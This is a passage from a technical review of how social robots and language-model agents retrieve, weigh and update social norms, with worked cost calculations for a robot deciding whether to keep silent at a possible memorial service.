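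When two norms conflict, agents follow the more salient one, so a driver could go through a red light to clear the road for an ambulance. Once a norm reaches maximum salience and agents have made the same decision about it ten times in a row, they comply automatically, without weighing costs and benefits. They start deliberating again if the norm's salience falls to zero and a competing norm becomes more salient. In a simulated market for web services, agents with this ability cooperated more and adapted better to changes than agents that only calculated their own advantage.

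Retrieval strength, by contrast, measures how easily one agent can recall a norm at a given moment. A norm can be high in salience and low in retrieval strength, or the reverse. Everyone in the reading room may take silence very seriously while the retrieval strength of the robot's own entry for it is −5.05. Offering coffee may matter little to anybody, but its retrieval strength is high if the robot has just done it. Retrieval strength also falls over time, whereas salience changes when the agent gets new social evidence, so a norm that nobody has tested for a month can keep its salience.

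Salience alone can't determine which norms to retrieve, because it doesn't indicate where a norm applies. "Keep quiet" would be as salient in the café as in the reading room. But designers could replace the base level with salience and keep the support from cues. Suppose "keep quiet" has a salience of 0.9, the phone norm 0.6 and "offer coffee" 0.4. With the cues from the earlier example, the totals are 1.54, 1.37 and 0.40. A threshold slightly above 1 would activate the first two norms and leave out the third. Since salience never exceeds 1, no norm could become active without some support from a cue.

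These salience values are invented, and the result depends on them. The robot would also have to collect the social evidence, which is scarce for rare norms, so staff would probably have to set the salience of the fire alarm norm by hand. Still, this repair addresses the cause of the problem by stopping the robot from treating its own recent habits as a sign of what other people expect.

### Memory systems for language-model agents

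Spreading activation has recently returned in memory systems for agents that run on language models. Such an agent may accumulate months of conversation, which it usually searches by retrieving the passages most similar in meaning to the current question. *SYNAPSE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. A user asks why they feel anxious today, and the cause is a scheduling conflict they mentioned weeks ago, in a message that doesn't resemble the question. A robot has a similar difficulty with norms, since the norm "keep silent" doesn't resemble the scene "rows of chairs and a framed portrait".

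SYNAPSE stores each turn of a conversation as a node in a network and, every five turns, has a language model extract the main concepts as further nodes. A question activates the nodes that match its keywords or its meaning. Activation then spreads in rounds:

$$u_i^{(t+1)} = (1-\delta)\,a_i^{(t)} + \sum_j \frac{S\,w_{ji}\,a_j^{(t)}}{\text{fan}(j)}$$

Here *a* is a node's activation, *u* is its provisional value for the next round, and *w* is the weight of a link. With δ at 0.5, each node keeps half its activation and receives more from its neighbours, scaled by *S*, which is 0.8. SYNAPSE uses the fan effect from ACT-R, but it divides by the fan instead of subtracting the fan's logarithm. A link from a cue with 20 connections is therefore weak, but it never becomes negative as it can in ACT-R.

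Next, the strongest nodes inhibit the weaker ones:

$$\hat{u}_i = \max\Big(0,\; u_i - \beta \sum_{k:\,u_k > u_i} (u_k - u_i)\Big)$$

The sum covers only the seven most active nodes, and β sets the strength of the inhibition. A final function converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. After three rounds, SYNAPSE scores each node by combining its activation, its similarity to the question and its general importance in the network. It passes the 30 highest-scoring nodes to the language model, so unlike ACT-R and Soar, it retrieves a set of items together.

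Jiang and colleagues tested SYNAPSE on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long fictional dialogues, with the small language model GPT-4o-mini. The score is F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. On average, SYNAPSE scored 40.5. Its lead over A-Mem, an earlier memory system, was 7.2 points, but the best rival, Zep, scored 39.7. SYNAPSE also put only about 814 tokens (short pieces of text) in front of the model for each question, compared with nearly 17,000 for methods that supply the whole conversation. The researchers then removed one mechanism at a time:

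| Version | Average score | Questions about time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 40.5 | 50.1 |
| Without inhibition | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| Without the fan effect | 36.1 | 48.5 |
| Without decay of activation | 30.7 | 14.2 |
| Similarity search alone | 25.2 | 14.7 |

The fan effect would probably help with norms too, because a robot's store also has a few very common cues, such as people and tables, that could otherwise dominate retrieval. The benefit of decay is more doubtful. Decay matters so much on LoCoMo because many of the questions are about time, and a newer fact often replaces an older one, such as an address after somebody moves house. A norm that the robot used recently doesn't replace one it used yesterday in another room, so strong decay could bring back the coffee problem.

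Inhibition could do harm by weakening a norm the robot needs. Suppose the phone norm has a provisional value of 0.9, "offer coffee" 0.6 and "keep quiet" 0.5, and β is 0.5. Inhibition leaves the phone norm at 0.9 and lowers "offer coffee" to 0.45. It halves "keep quiet", the norm the robot most needs, to 0.25 because the other two are stronger. Competition makes sense when a question has one right answer, but the norms of a setting have to work together, like the three that let somebody take a phone call in a library. Designers could limit inhibition to norms from different settings, so that the norms of the reading room jointly suppressed those of the café.

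SYNAPSE's links would also need adapting, because they connect items that occur close together or have similar meanings. Norms are more than associations, so such links would retrieve many things that are associated with a reading room but not required of anyone there.

SA-RAG, the system that Pavlović and colleagues built, uses spreading activation to find documents. Its update rule is simpler:

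$$a_j \leftarrow \min\Big(1,\; a_j + \sum_i a_i\, w_{ij}\Big)$$

Activation only rises, up to a maximum of 1, and anything that ends above 0.5 is retrieved. Pavlović and colleagues tested SA-RAG on 500 questions from each of two collections, with two language models. On one collection, SA-RAG gave the most correct answers of all the methods with one model, but a plain similarity search that returned 30 passages did slightly better with the other. On the second collection, SA-RAG and another graph-based system each came first with one of the two models.

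The paper's warning about unlimited spreading may matter more for norms than these scores. Earlier researchers found that if activation spreads without limits, it settles into a fixed pattern that hardly depends on the question. A robot that retrieved norms this way would activate nearly the same ones in every room. The risk is especially high in the small-world networks that Malle and colleagues expect, where "hold the door for people with full hands" could carry activation from the reading room straight back to the café. To prevent this, designers would have to limit the number of steps, weaken the activation at each step, or both.

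Systems that learn from their own retrievals can also make errors permanent. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (Danig, 2026) proposes a design of this kind, without measurements, and lists ways it could fail. For example, frequently retrieved items could crowd out rare but decisive ones. Soar raises a chunk's base level whenever it retrieves the chunk. If the robot does the same and wrongly retrieves "offer coffee" in the reading room, the norm's activation jumps from −2.05 to about +0.12 a second later, which makes another mistake more likely. Danig recommends strengthening an item only after evidence that using it was right. The robot could wait to see whether the reader accepts the coffee or objects.

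None of these researchers report testing a robot that retrieved its norms by spreading activation. The evidence for ACT-R's equations comes mostly from people remembering facts such as where the hippie was, and SYNAPSE and SA-RAG answered questions about text. The EMIL agents followed norms, but in a simulated market and with a different mechanism. In a simple first test, the robot could go to the reading room one minute, one hour and one day after serving coffee, and the researchers would record which norms it retrieved each time. If the retrieved norms changed with the delay while the room stayed the same, recency would be overriding the cues.

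## Choosing norms when the context is uncertain

Even with good cues and a well-ordered store of norms, a robot will sometimes have to act before it knows the occasion. Suppose it arrives at the hall with its lunch announcement and can see only some flowers and a few seated people. From these it estimates a probability of 0.5 for a shared meal, 0.3 for a memorial service and 0.2 for a club meeting. It now has to decide whether to activate the norm of silence.

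Here the robot knows the norms of all three events but not which event is going on. On another day it may know that the chess club is meeting but not whether this club minds interruptions. Another look into the hall can resolve uncertainty about the context, but it helps little with uncertainty about the norm, because the robot would have to find out what the club's members do and what they demand of one another.

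### How probable a norm has to be

A robot that doubts the context can still calculate how probable it is that a norm applies. For each context it is considering, it multiplies the probability of the context by the probability that the norm holds there, then adds up the results:

$$P(\text{norm applies}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{cues}) \times P(\text{norm holds in } c)$$

If the norm of silence holds at every memorial service and at neither of the other events, the sum is 0.3. A norm against walking in front of a speaker would hold at both services and club meetings, so its sum would be 0.5, even though a meal is more likely than either of them.

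Whether 0.3 is enough depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle for programs that sort things into classes, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If *p* is the probability that the norm applies, leaving it off costs *p* times the cost of a missed activation, on average. Switching it on costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless one. The robot should therefore activate the norm when

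$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}} < p\,c_{\text{miss}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose the staff, on a scale of their choosing, rate the harm of speaking at a memorial service as 10 and the harm of needless silence as 2, because some people miss their lunch. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 10), or 1/6, and 0.3 is well above it.

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
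|---|---|
| Assumes the most probable context, a meal, and speaks | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Keeps silent | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Asks a quiet question that costs 1 and settles the matter | 1 |
| Asks the same question aloud in the hall | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 |

A meal is the best single guess, but a robot that acts on it ignores that interrupting a memorial service is much worse than delaying the soup. Asking is the best option if somebody in the corridor can answer, but the worst if the robot has to ask aloud in the hall, because the question itself would break the silence. If asking quietly carries a penalty of 1, it is the best choice when the probability of a service is between 0.1 and 0.5. Below that range the robot should announce lunch, and above it the robot should keep quiet without asking.

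The staff don't have to get the costs exactly right. If the probability of a service is 0.3, silence remains the better choice as long as interrupting a service is at least two and a third times as bad as staying quiet unnecessarily. Errors in the probabilities can do more harm. If the robot is overconfident and calculates 0.05 in situations that turn out to be services 30% of the time, it will speak during all of those services.

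### When the norm itself is in doubt

Sarathy and colleagues attach an interval to each rule to represent doubt about the norm. The two ends of the interval come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining uncertain evidence. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1, so a robot that gives a probability of 0.5 to "the chess club minds interruptions" must also give 0.5 to the opposite. The robot could assign these same probabilities after watching the club for a year or without ever having seen it.

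Dempster-Shafer theory allows the robot to leave part of the question open. The robot divides a total of 1, known as mass, among sets of possibilities. Suppose it puts 0.6 on "the norm holds", 0.1 on "the norm does not hold" and 0.3 on "either". By the definitions that Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle give in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, the belief in the norm is the mass that supports it, and the plausibility is 1 minus the mass that counts against it:

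$$\text{Bel} = 0.6, \qquad \text{Pl} = 1 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

The interval is therefore [0.6, 0.9], and its width is the 0.3 that the robot has not assigned for or against the norm. A norm for which the robot has no evidence gets [0, 1]. If the robot has plenty of evidence but it is evenly split, the interval is close to [0.5, 0.5].

An interval's width is easy to confuse with its position. In a library example, Sarathy and colleagues give a duty to talk the interval [0, 0.3] and a ban on talking [0.3, 0.6]. Both intervals have a width of 0.3, although they describe the first as tight and the second as wider. The intervals differ in position, since the evidence is clearly against the duty but could go either way on the ban.

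### Learning the intervals

For the frame of 14 candidate library permissions, the learning algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues treats every combination of yes and no as a possibility, which makes 16,384 of them, and puts all the mass on the whole set. Each norm therefore starts at [0, 1]. The algorithm then takes one person's answers at a time. For each norm *N*, it works out the belief and plausibility that these answers, *d*, would justify, and mixes them with the old values:

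$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bel}_{\text{new}}(N) &= p_1\,\text{Bel}_{\text{old}}(N) + p_2\,\text{Bel}(N \mid d)\\
\text{Pl}_{\text{new}}(N) &= p_1\,\text{Pl}_{\text{old}}(N) + p_2\,\text{Pl}(N \mid d)
\end{aligned}$$

The weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the old evidence counts relative to the new. A clear "yes" makes both conditional values 1, and a clear "no" makes both 0. With *p*₂ at 0.1, the interval for "you may whisper" would go from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1] after one yes, to [0.19, 1] after a second, and to about [0.17, 0.90] after a no.

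Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on the judgments of 30 people from the recognition task with the pictures. They picked six actions for the library and six for the jogging path. Four (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) were the same for both, so the algorithm had to learn, for example, that people may run on the path but not in the library. As it went through the answers once, in a fixed order, the intervals narrowed and closed in on the share of people who had said yes. Repeated runs in random orders produced nearly the same intervals.

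The test shows that the algorithm can keep two contexts apart, but the task was easy. Simple counting would give the share of people who said yes, and the algorithm was always given the place each answer was about.

The updating rule also has a peculiarity. Every clear answer shrinks the interval by the same factor, whether or not it agrees with the earlier ones, so the width shows how many answers the robot has received and nothing about how far people disagree. If the weights stay fixed, late answers also count for more. With *p*₂ at 0.1, the last of 30 people has about 21 times as much influence as the first. Designers could avoid this by giving the *n*th answer a weight of 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* answers, *y* of them yes, the interval would be

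$$\left[\frac{y}{n+1},\ \frac{y+1}{n+1}\right]$$

in whatever order the answers came. A single yes would then produce [0.5, 1], which is more sensible than the [1, 1] that Pepper stored after one answer.

Uncertainty about the context can also distort what a robot learns about norms. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle simulated two agents that learned permissions while moving from a library into a boardroom. One agent always had its correct location, while the other's location was uncertain near the door, so it counted what it observed there as evidence about both rooms, to different degrees.

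| Permission | People who agreed | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure near the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

The unsure agent ended up with narrower intervals, typically about 0.22 wide instead of 0.37, because it used the observations near the door twice. Across four actions in two rooms, its interval missed the actual share of people in six of the eight combinations, while the other agent's interval always contained it. Not knowing where it was had made the unsure agent more confident about the norms, and it concluded that talking in a library is probably fine. A robot would do better not to learn from what it observes in doorways.

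This result also bears on a dispute over what the intervals mean. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle write that the interval contains the true probability. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) presents the opposing view, that belief and plausibility in Dempster-Shafer theory should not be read as limits on an unknown true probability. The unsure agent's intervals give designers good reason to be careful when interpreting them, since a narrow interval can rest on evidence about the wrong room.

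### From an interval to an action

A robot can act without narrowing an interval if both ends lie on the same side of the activation threshold. It should activate the norm if they are above the threshold and leave it inactive if they are below. Suppose the robot at the hall door is also unsure whether the club wants silence at its meetings, and has an interval of [0.1, 0.6] for that norm. The probability that silence applies is then between 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32 and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both values are above the threshold of 1/6, so the robot can keep quiet without finding out what the club wants.

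If the threshold falls inside the interval, the robot needs a further rule. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews the candidates. A pessimistic rule selects the action with the best worst-case outcome, and an optimistic rule selects the one with the best possible outcome. Other rules use a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes or minimise possible regret. The choice of rule matters. In an example about investing in one of five companies, five standard rules lead to four different choices.

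Suppose the overall interval for silence is [0.05, 0.3]. In the worst case, the expected loss is 1.9 for silence and 3 for speaking, so a pessimistic robot keeps quiet. In the best case, the losses are 1.4 and 0.5, so an optimistic robot speaks. A method Smets proposed in 1990, also covered in *Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022), divides the uncommitted mass equally among the possibilities. This gives silence a probability of 0.175, just enough for the robot to keep quiet.

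Pessimism works badly for norms about which the robot has no evidence, though it seems right at a memorial service. When a norm's interval is [0, 1], a pessimistic robot activates it if violating it would be worse than complying needlessly. Nobody has told the robot that visitors don't mind its status light or the sound of its wheels, and it could hardly move if it obeyed every possible norm against such things. Splitting the mass equally doesn't help, because each of these norms would get a probability of 0.5. The robot needs some prior idea of how rare norms are, but Sarathy and colleagues see the lack of priors as an advantage of Dempster-Shafer theory.

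When a robot is unsure of the context, assuming that all contexts are equally likely is also a poor substitute for knowing their probabilities, because the result depends on how the contexts are divided. Denœux shows that an investor who assumes equal probabilities can switch companies after one economic scenario is split in two according to whether there is life on Mars. In the hall, a robot that treated its three events as equally likely would give the memorial service a probability of 1/3. If the designers then listed hot and cold meals separately, this probability would drop to 1/4, although nothing about the hall had changed.

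### Inferring norms from what people do

Bayesian norm inference starts with a prior. It treats each possible norm as a hypothesis about why people behave as they do, and people seem to reason in a similar way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked participants about a diner who leaves a tray on the table although the restaurant has a place to return it. Participants then thought a norm of returning trays was less likely to exist. Their estimate rose again if they supposed that another customer had asked the diner to take the tray back. Predictions from models that combined norms with personal desires had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with these judgments, although a model with only desires did as well as the weakest of them.

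Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, built agents that learn norms by this kind of inference. Each agent gives every possible norm a probability and updates it whenever it sees somebody act:

$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{norm}) \times P(\text{norm})$$

To estimate how likely an action is under a norm, the agent predicts what others would plan to do if they followed it. Some actions are therefore much stronger evidence than others. If a visitor to the reading room goes out into the rain to take a call, the robot learns a lot, because few people would do that without a norm. It learns less from a visitor who sits quietly with a book, since they would probably have done so anyway. The interval method, by contrast, counts each visitor as one endorsement unless somebody gives them different weights.

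Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the agents in a simulated orchard, where they collected apples and had to keep a river clean. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms and considered 68 possible ones. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the practised norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were among those practised. In some runs, for example, it inferred a ban on moving while the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others cleaned the river regularly and it never saw anyone move in that state. Some of the extra norms were harmless variants of real ones. The newcomer also gave a probability of only 0.4 to a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, probably because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to do it, and a norm that people often fail to keep is hard to detect.

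The newcomer obeys a norm once its probability passes a threshold, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned at 0.95. By the cost rule, 0.95 is the right threshold for action only if obeying a norm needlessly is 19 times as bad as breaking it. But at a memorial service, breaking the norm is much worse than obeying it needlessly. In other experiments, the agents sampled a set of norms according to their probabilities, obeyed it for ten steps and then sampled again. This helps a group of agents explore, but at the hall door a robot that did this would speak seven times out of ten, at an expected cost of 2.52 instead of 1.4.

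Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's general formula takes the value of an action and subtracts the penalty for each norm the action would violate, multiplied by the probability that the norm exists. Suppose a visitor at the hall door asks where the toilets are, and answering is worth 4. If the norm of silence has a probability of 0.3 and a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for speaking is 3, so the robot should answer. A robot that had activated the norm at full strength would compare 4 with 10 and say nothing. Weighting norms by probability is therefore the better design if the planner can do the computation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use thresholds and random draws instead because it is hard to average over every possible set of norms.

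Intervals and Bayesian probabilities can lead to different actions after the same observations. Suppose ten people's phones ring in the reading room, and five of them take the call there. If the robot treats each person as a vote, with equal weights, the interval for a ban on calls is [0.45, 0.55]. With a threshold of 1/6, it would obey the ban. A Bayesian robot might assume that people break an existing ban one time in ten and take half their calls if there is no ban. The observations are then about 165 times as likely without a ban as with one. If the robot starts at even odds, the probability of a ban falls to 0.6%, and the robot talks on the phone.

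The results differ because the interval estimates how many people support the norm, while the Bayesian probability concerns whether the norm exists. The quieter robot is right if the visitors still demand quiet from one another. A Bayesian robot could reach the same conclusion if it also considered reproaches, as Tan and Ong's participants did.

The two methods also start with different values for each norm. The learners in the orchard start with a low probability for every norm, so a robot built like them would behave in a new building as though nothing were forbidden. A starting interval of [0, 1] at least indicates that the robot knows nothing about a norm and should learn more.

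### Playing safe

A robot could avoid most of this arithmetic by obeying every norm that might apply, but it would then ignore how likely each context is. The approach often works for prohibitions, since a robot can refrain from any number of things at once. At the hall, it would keep silent and stay out of the aisle, and only people waiting for lunch would object. But if every meal had a 1% chance of being a memorial service, the robot would never announce lunch. It would accept an expected loss of 1.98 each time to avoid one of 0.1.

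Prescriptions can make the rule impossible to follow. Suppose helpers must keep the hall door open during a memorial service, so late mourners can slip in, but keep it shut during a club's secret ballot. The robot can't do both, and leaving the door ajar would probably satisfy neither group. Both norms may still pass their thresholds. If the loss is 6 for shutting out mourners, 4 for exposing the ballot, and 0.5 for following either norm at a meal, the thresholds are about 0.08 and 0.11, well below the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2.

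The robot then has to compare actions instead of norms. Keeping the door open has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05, and shutting it has one of 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.05, so the robot should leave it open. Choosing the strictest norm wouldn't have helped, because neither is stricter. That rule works only where norms form a scale, such as silence, whispering and normal speech, and even there it makes the robot overreact to improbable contexts.

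Waiting also has consequences, since it leaves the door as it was. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated household scenes for testing models that control robots, includes a clearer case. A young child asks for a cup that she thinks contains juice, but the robot knows it contains wine. If the robot only refuses, it fails the test, because the cup is still within her reach. To pass, it has to move the cup away.

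Looking again is often the best of these fallbacks, provided the robot looks for something that could change its decision. Suppose a framed portrait stands at the front of 80% of memorial services and 2% of other events. If the robot checks for a portrait and speaks only when there is none, its expected loss falls from 1.4 to about 0.63. If checking adds 0.2, the total is 0.83, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking a question.

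### Asking

When a robot can't tell by looking which norm applies, telling it the norm works much better than leaving it to infer the norm. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language models into simulated cafés and shops with deliberately arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who broke the norm received a visible red cross. After 200 steps of practice, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its tasks without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

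The models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply, but a robot at a memorial service can't learn the norms by breaking them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as a norm that agents keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed norm without a penalty, but dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself.

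Models can also make good use of what people tell them. In LUDIUS, Kim and colleagues gave the robot the customs of a family celebrating the Korean New Year, then reversed some of them, so that children should eat before their elders. Models that had followed the original custom followed the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases. The best models from six companies also passed about 88% of the scenes with ambiguous instructions, in which the robot has to decide whether to act, wait or ask. But the residents were simulated, and real people may give less helpful answers.

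*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses when a robot should ask what somebody wants. A model scores each possible behaviour from 0 to 1 for how well it fits an instruction, and the robot asks a short question if the instruction is ambiguous. Designers could apply the same idea to norms, but ambiguity alone is a poor reason to ask. If two equally likely contexts have the same norms, the answer makes no difference. At the hall, the question is worth asking even though the memorial service is only the second most likely event.

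*PACT* (2026) includes prompts that give the model a daily budget of questions and the number it has already asked. Under a budget, asking a question now uses up one the robot may need later. With the numbers used for the hall, even a perfect answer about silence is worth at most 1.67, when the probability of a service is exactly 1/6, so a robot with one question left might do better to save it.

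The answer also has to be right. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out that people give wrong or uncertain answers to questions they find hard, which leads to more questions. Their robot finds out which of several similar objects a person means by asking about the visual feature that best separates them. If several features are equally good, it chooses the one that people notice most easily. At the hall, asking becomes worse than plain silence once more than one answer in eleven is wrong. "Is this a memorial service?" is therefore a better question for a passing volunteer than "What are the norms here?"

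A clarifying question can also do harm by implying that the request is permissible. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed 80 people one of two videos in which a man tells a Pepper robot to steal the cash box from an office. In one, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either, because stealing is forbidden. People who heard the question were more inclined to think the robot would consider the theft permissible, and also rated it as more permissible themselves. The study had no group that heard neither reply, so the question may have weakened the norm or the refusal may have strengthened it.

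They propose that the robot simulate every interpretation of a command before it speaks. If several are permissible and feasible, it asks only about those. If only one is, the robot states that assumption and begins. If none is, it explains why. This works only if the robot has already identified which norms apply. Suppose somebody at the hall door tells it to put on some music. If the robot hasn't detected that a funeral is under way, both jazz and pop will pass the simulation, and it will ask which one to play within earshot of the mourners. It should first find out what the occasion is, perhaps by showing that question on its screen to the person nearest the door.

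## Keeping the set of active norms current during action

Once the robot has activated the right norms, it has to act on them and stop when they no longer apply. This is harder in the middle of a task than when the robot enters a room, because its plans are half finished and the people around it can start a new activity at any moment.

### What active norms do to a plan

In the scheme from Malle and colleagues described earlier, prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm them and prohibitions stop them. Suppose a robot is serving a shared meal. The prescription to clear empty plates gives it a goal without anyone asking. A diner then asks it to fetch a newspaper from the reading room. No prescription for servers covers newspapers, so Malle and colleagues would have the robot say that this is not one of its duties and ask for clarification. If the robot had a stored permission to run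 small errands, that permission would confirm the goal and the robot would not need to ask.

Even a robot that relies mainly on prescriptions, as Malle and colleagues recommend, can pursue a safe goal in a bad way. For example, a robot server should clear plates, but the shortest route to them may run between a speaker and the audience. The robot therefore still has to check its prohibitions, which raises the question of when it should do so.

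Checking everything in advance is hopeless. If the robot can choose among ten actions at each step, and an errand takes six steps, there are a million possible plans. With 300 stored prohibitions, the number of comparisons is

$$10^6 \times 6 \times 300 = 1.8 \times 10^9$$

A seventh step raises it to 21 billion by increasing the number of plans. Restricting the norms to those of the current context helps but doesn't solve the problem, because cutting the store from 300 prohibitions to 30 saves less than the seventh step adds.

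The robot can avoid most of this work by generating a plan first and then looking up only the prohibitions on the actions in it. If each action has four prohibitions stored under it, a six-step plan needs 24 lookups. Even if the planner discards nine such plans before one passes, the total is 240. People may do something similar, if they retrieve prohibitions only when they consider the forbidden act.

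Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, build this kind of check into ordinary agent software. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent chooses among ready-made plans for its goals. The designers replace every prohibited action in a plan with a link to the norm. In the hall, "speak aloud" would become a link to the norm of silence. When the plan reaches the link, the agent has up to three options: leave the action out, perform it knowingly and accept the consequences, or perform it freely because the norm doesn't apply to this agent. Winikoff and colleagues also describe an earlier approach that suppresses plans when a prohibition comes into force, so the agent can't break the norm on purpose, even to call for help.

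A check at the moment of action can come too late. If a robot remembers the norm of silence only in the middle of the hall, it has already driven through the audience. Winikoff and colleagues therefore attach the costs of obeying or violating the norm to the plan that contains the link. In their example, an agent that ignores the need for a ticket may treat public transport as free, while one that counts the ticket price or the possible fine may decide to drive. Similarly, the robot could determine before setting off that announcing lunch by voice carries a penalty, and use the screen by the door instead.

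The penalties need a scale, and Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, suggest one from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. They treat efficiency as a mild prescription of perhaps 0.3, so a short cut past the speaker would lose more than it gained by saving time. They penalize the robot for violations but don't reward it for compliance. Otherwise it could score very well by standing still, because it would collect endless rewards for the countless prohibitions it was not breaking.

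### What the planner leaves out

A robot that checks a norm only when a relevant action comes up will miss the norm if its planner has no entry for the action or its side effects. Suppose the robot is making coffee in a kitchen next to a hall during a memorial service. Its planner describes "grind beans" as an action that produces ground coffee. Because the description doesn't mention noise, the robot runs the grinder without checking the norm of silence, and the mourners hear it through the wall.

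A missing entry in the norm store has the same effect. In the 2020 design, an action with no norm in the current context counts as irrelevant to that context, so if a norm has been left out, the robot treats the action as if it were permitted.

Bans on actions are easier to check than bans on outcomes. A robot can obey "don't speak" without predicting anything, but to obey "don't disturb the service" it has to predict the effects of each action. Winikoff and colleagues note that BDI platforms don't provide this kind of look-ahead. Their workaround is to ban the actions that lead to the outcome, for instance boarding a train without a ticket rather than being on a train without one. They concede that the two bans are not equivalent, but find that the substitution often works. To keep the robot from disturbing the service, the designers would have to ban grinding beans, stacking plates and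 reversing with the alarm on, and they would probably leave something out. A microphone that measured how loud the robot was would detect noise from any source, but only after the noise had started.

### When a norm starts and stops

A norm that the robot stores without an end condition is only half specified. Kammler, Mellema and Dignum, in *Agents dealing with Norms and Regulations*, describe norms for simulated people with a format called ADICDlRO, an acronym of its seven elements. Two of the centre's norms would look like this:

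| Element | Silence during a speech | Holding the door |
|---|---|---|
| A: who the norm is for | servers and helpers | helpers |
| D: its type | must not | must |
| I: its aim | speak aloud | hold the door |
| C: when it is active | from the start of the speech until general talk resumes | while somebody with full hands is approaching |
| Dl: deadline | none | before the person reaches the door |
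| R: repair after a violation | apologise quietly | go back and open the door |
| O: or else | staff send the robot out | the visitor complains |

Element C contains the activation and deactivation conditions. The deadline matters mainly for prescriptions, because the robot needs to know the time by which it must act. If an agent breaks the norm, the repair and the punishment take effect at the next time step.

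The deactivation condition doesn't have to be the opposite of the activation condition. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, store the two separately. In their example, a norm that obliges firefighters to abort a rescue activates when the situation becomes risky and expires only when the fire is out, so a brief lull in the flames doesn't cancel it. The norm of silence also needs a separate deactivation condition, so that it doesn't lapse in the pause between two speakers.

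Criado and colleagues also keep the general norm separate from its instances. An instance binds one agent in one situation, such as this firefighter in this building, and disappears when it expires, while the general norm stays in the store. Each instance has a degree of relevance. In their example, the firefighter believes to degree 0.5 that the situation is risky, and the norm has an importance of 0.64, pooled from three experts' opinions. The instance's relevance is the product of the two, 0.32. A single number is convenient for planning, but a grave norm that probably doesn't apply can get the same number as a minor one that certainly does. A robot might need to check the situation again in the first case and simply comply in the second.

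### When a meal becomes a memorial

Suppose the robot enters the hall at 12:30, recognises a shared meal and starts clearing plates. At 12:50 a woman stands up and begins to talk about a club member who died last week. The tables, the soup and the diners are still in place. The robot is halfway between two tables, and its next planned action is to call out that there is more soup. Whether it does so depends on when it updates its active norms.

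| Update policy | When the robot takes account of the speech | What the policy misses |
|---|---|---|
| On entering a place | The next time it comes back from the kitchen | Every change that happens while it is in the room |
| On detected events | When it detects that one person is addressing the room | Changes that the designers didn't list as events |
| Before every action | Just before it would call out | Changes during a long action, and duties that arise while it is idle |

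If the robot updates its active norms only when it enters a room, the norms it follows depend on when it last came through a door. If it had happened to take a full tray to the kitchen at 12:51, it would have kept quiet when it came back. This policy takes little computation, and it works in the café and the reading room, where the norms seldom change while the robot is inside.

Event detection handles the speech only if the designers listed an event that marks its start. If they listed only "somebody taps a glass" and the woman starts talking without a tap, the robot misses the speech and calls out.

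Updating before every action doesn't require a list of events, but it takes more time. A robot that acts every five seconds would update 5,760 times in an eight-hour shift. If each update took half a second, the robot would be about a tenth slower. It would hardly move if each update took 42 seconds, the time Pepper needed to recognise a room. Criado and colleagues' agents follow a similar policy, updating their norms in the perception phase of each reasoning cycle, before they decide what to do.

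Prohibitions and prescriptions also need different policies. The robot can wait to check a prohibition until it is about to do the forbidden thing, but no proposed action would prompt it to check a prescription. If a late mourner approaches with a wreath in both arms while the robot is standing idle, only an event can prompt it to open the door. In the hall, it is probably best to use events for prescriptions and a check before each action for prohibitions. A long action, such as playing a two-minute announcement, should also stop when an event changes the norms.

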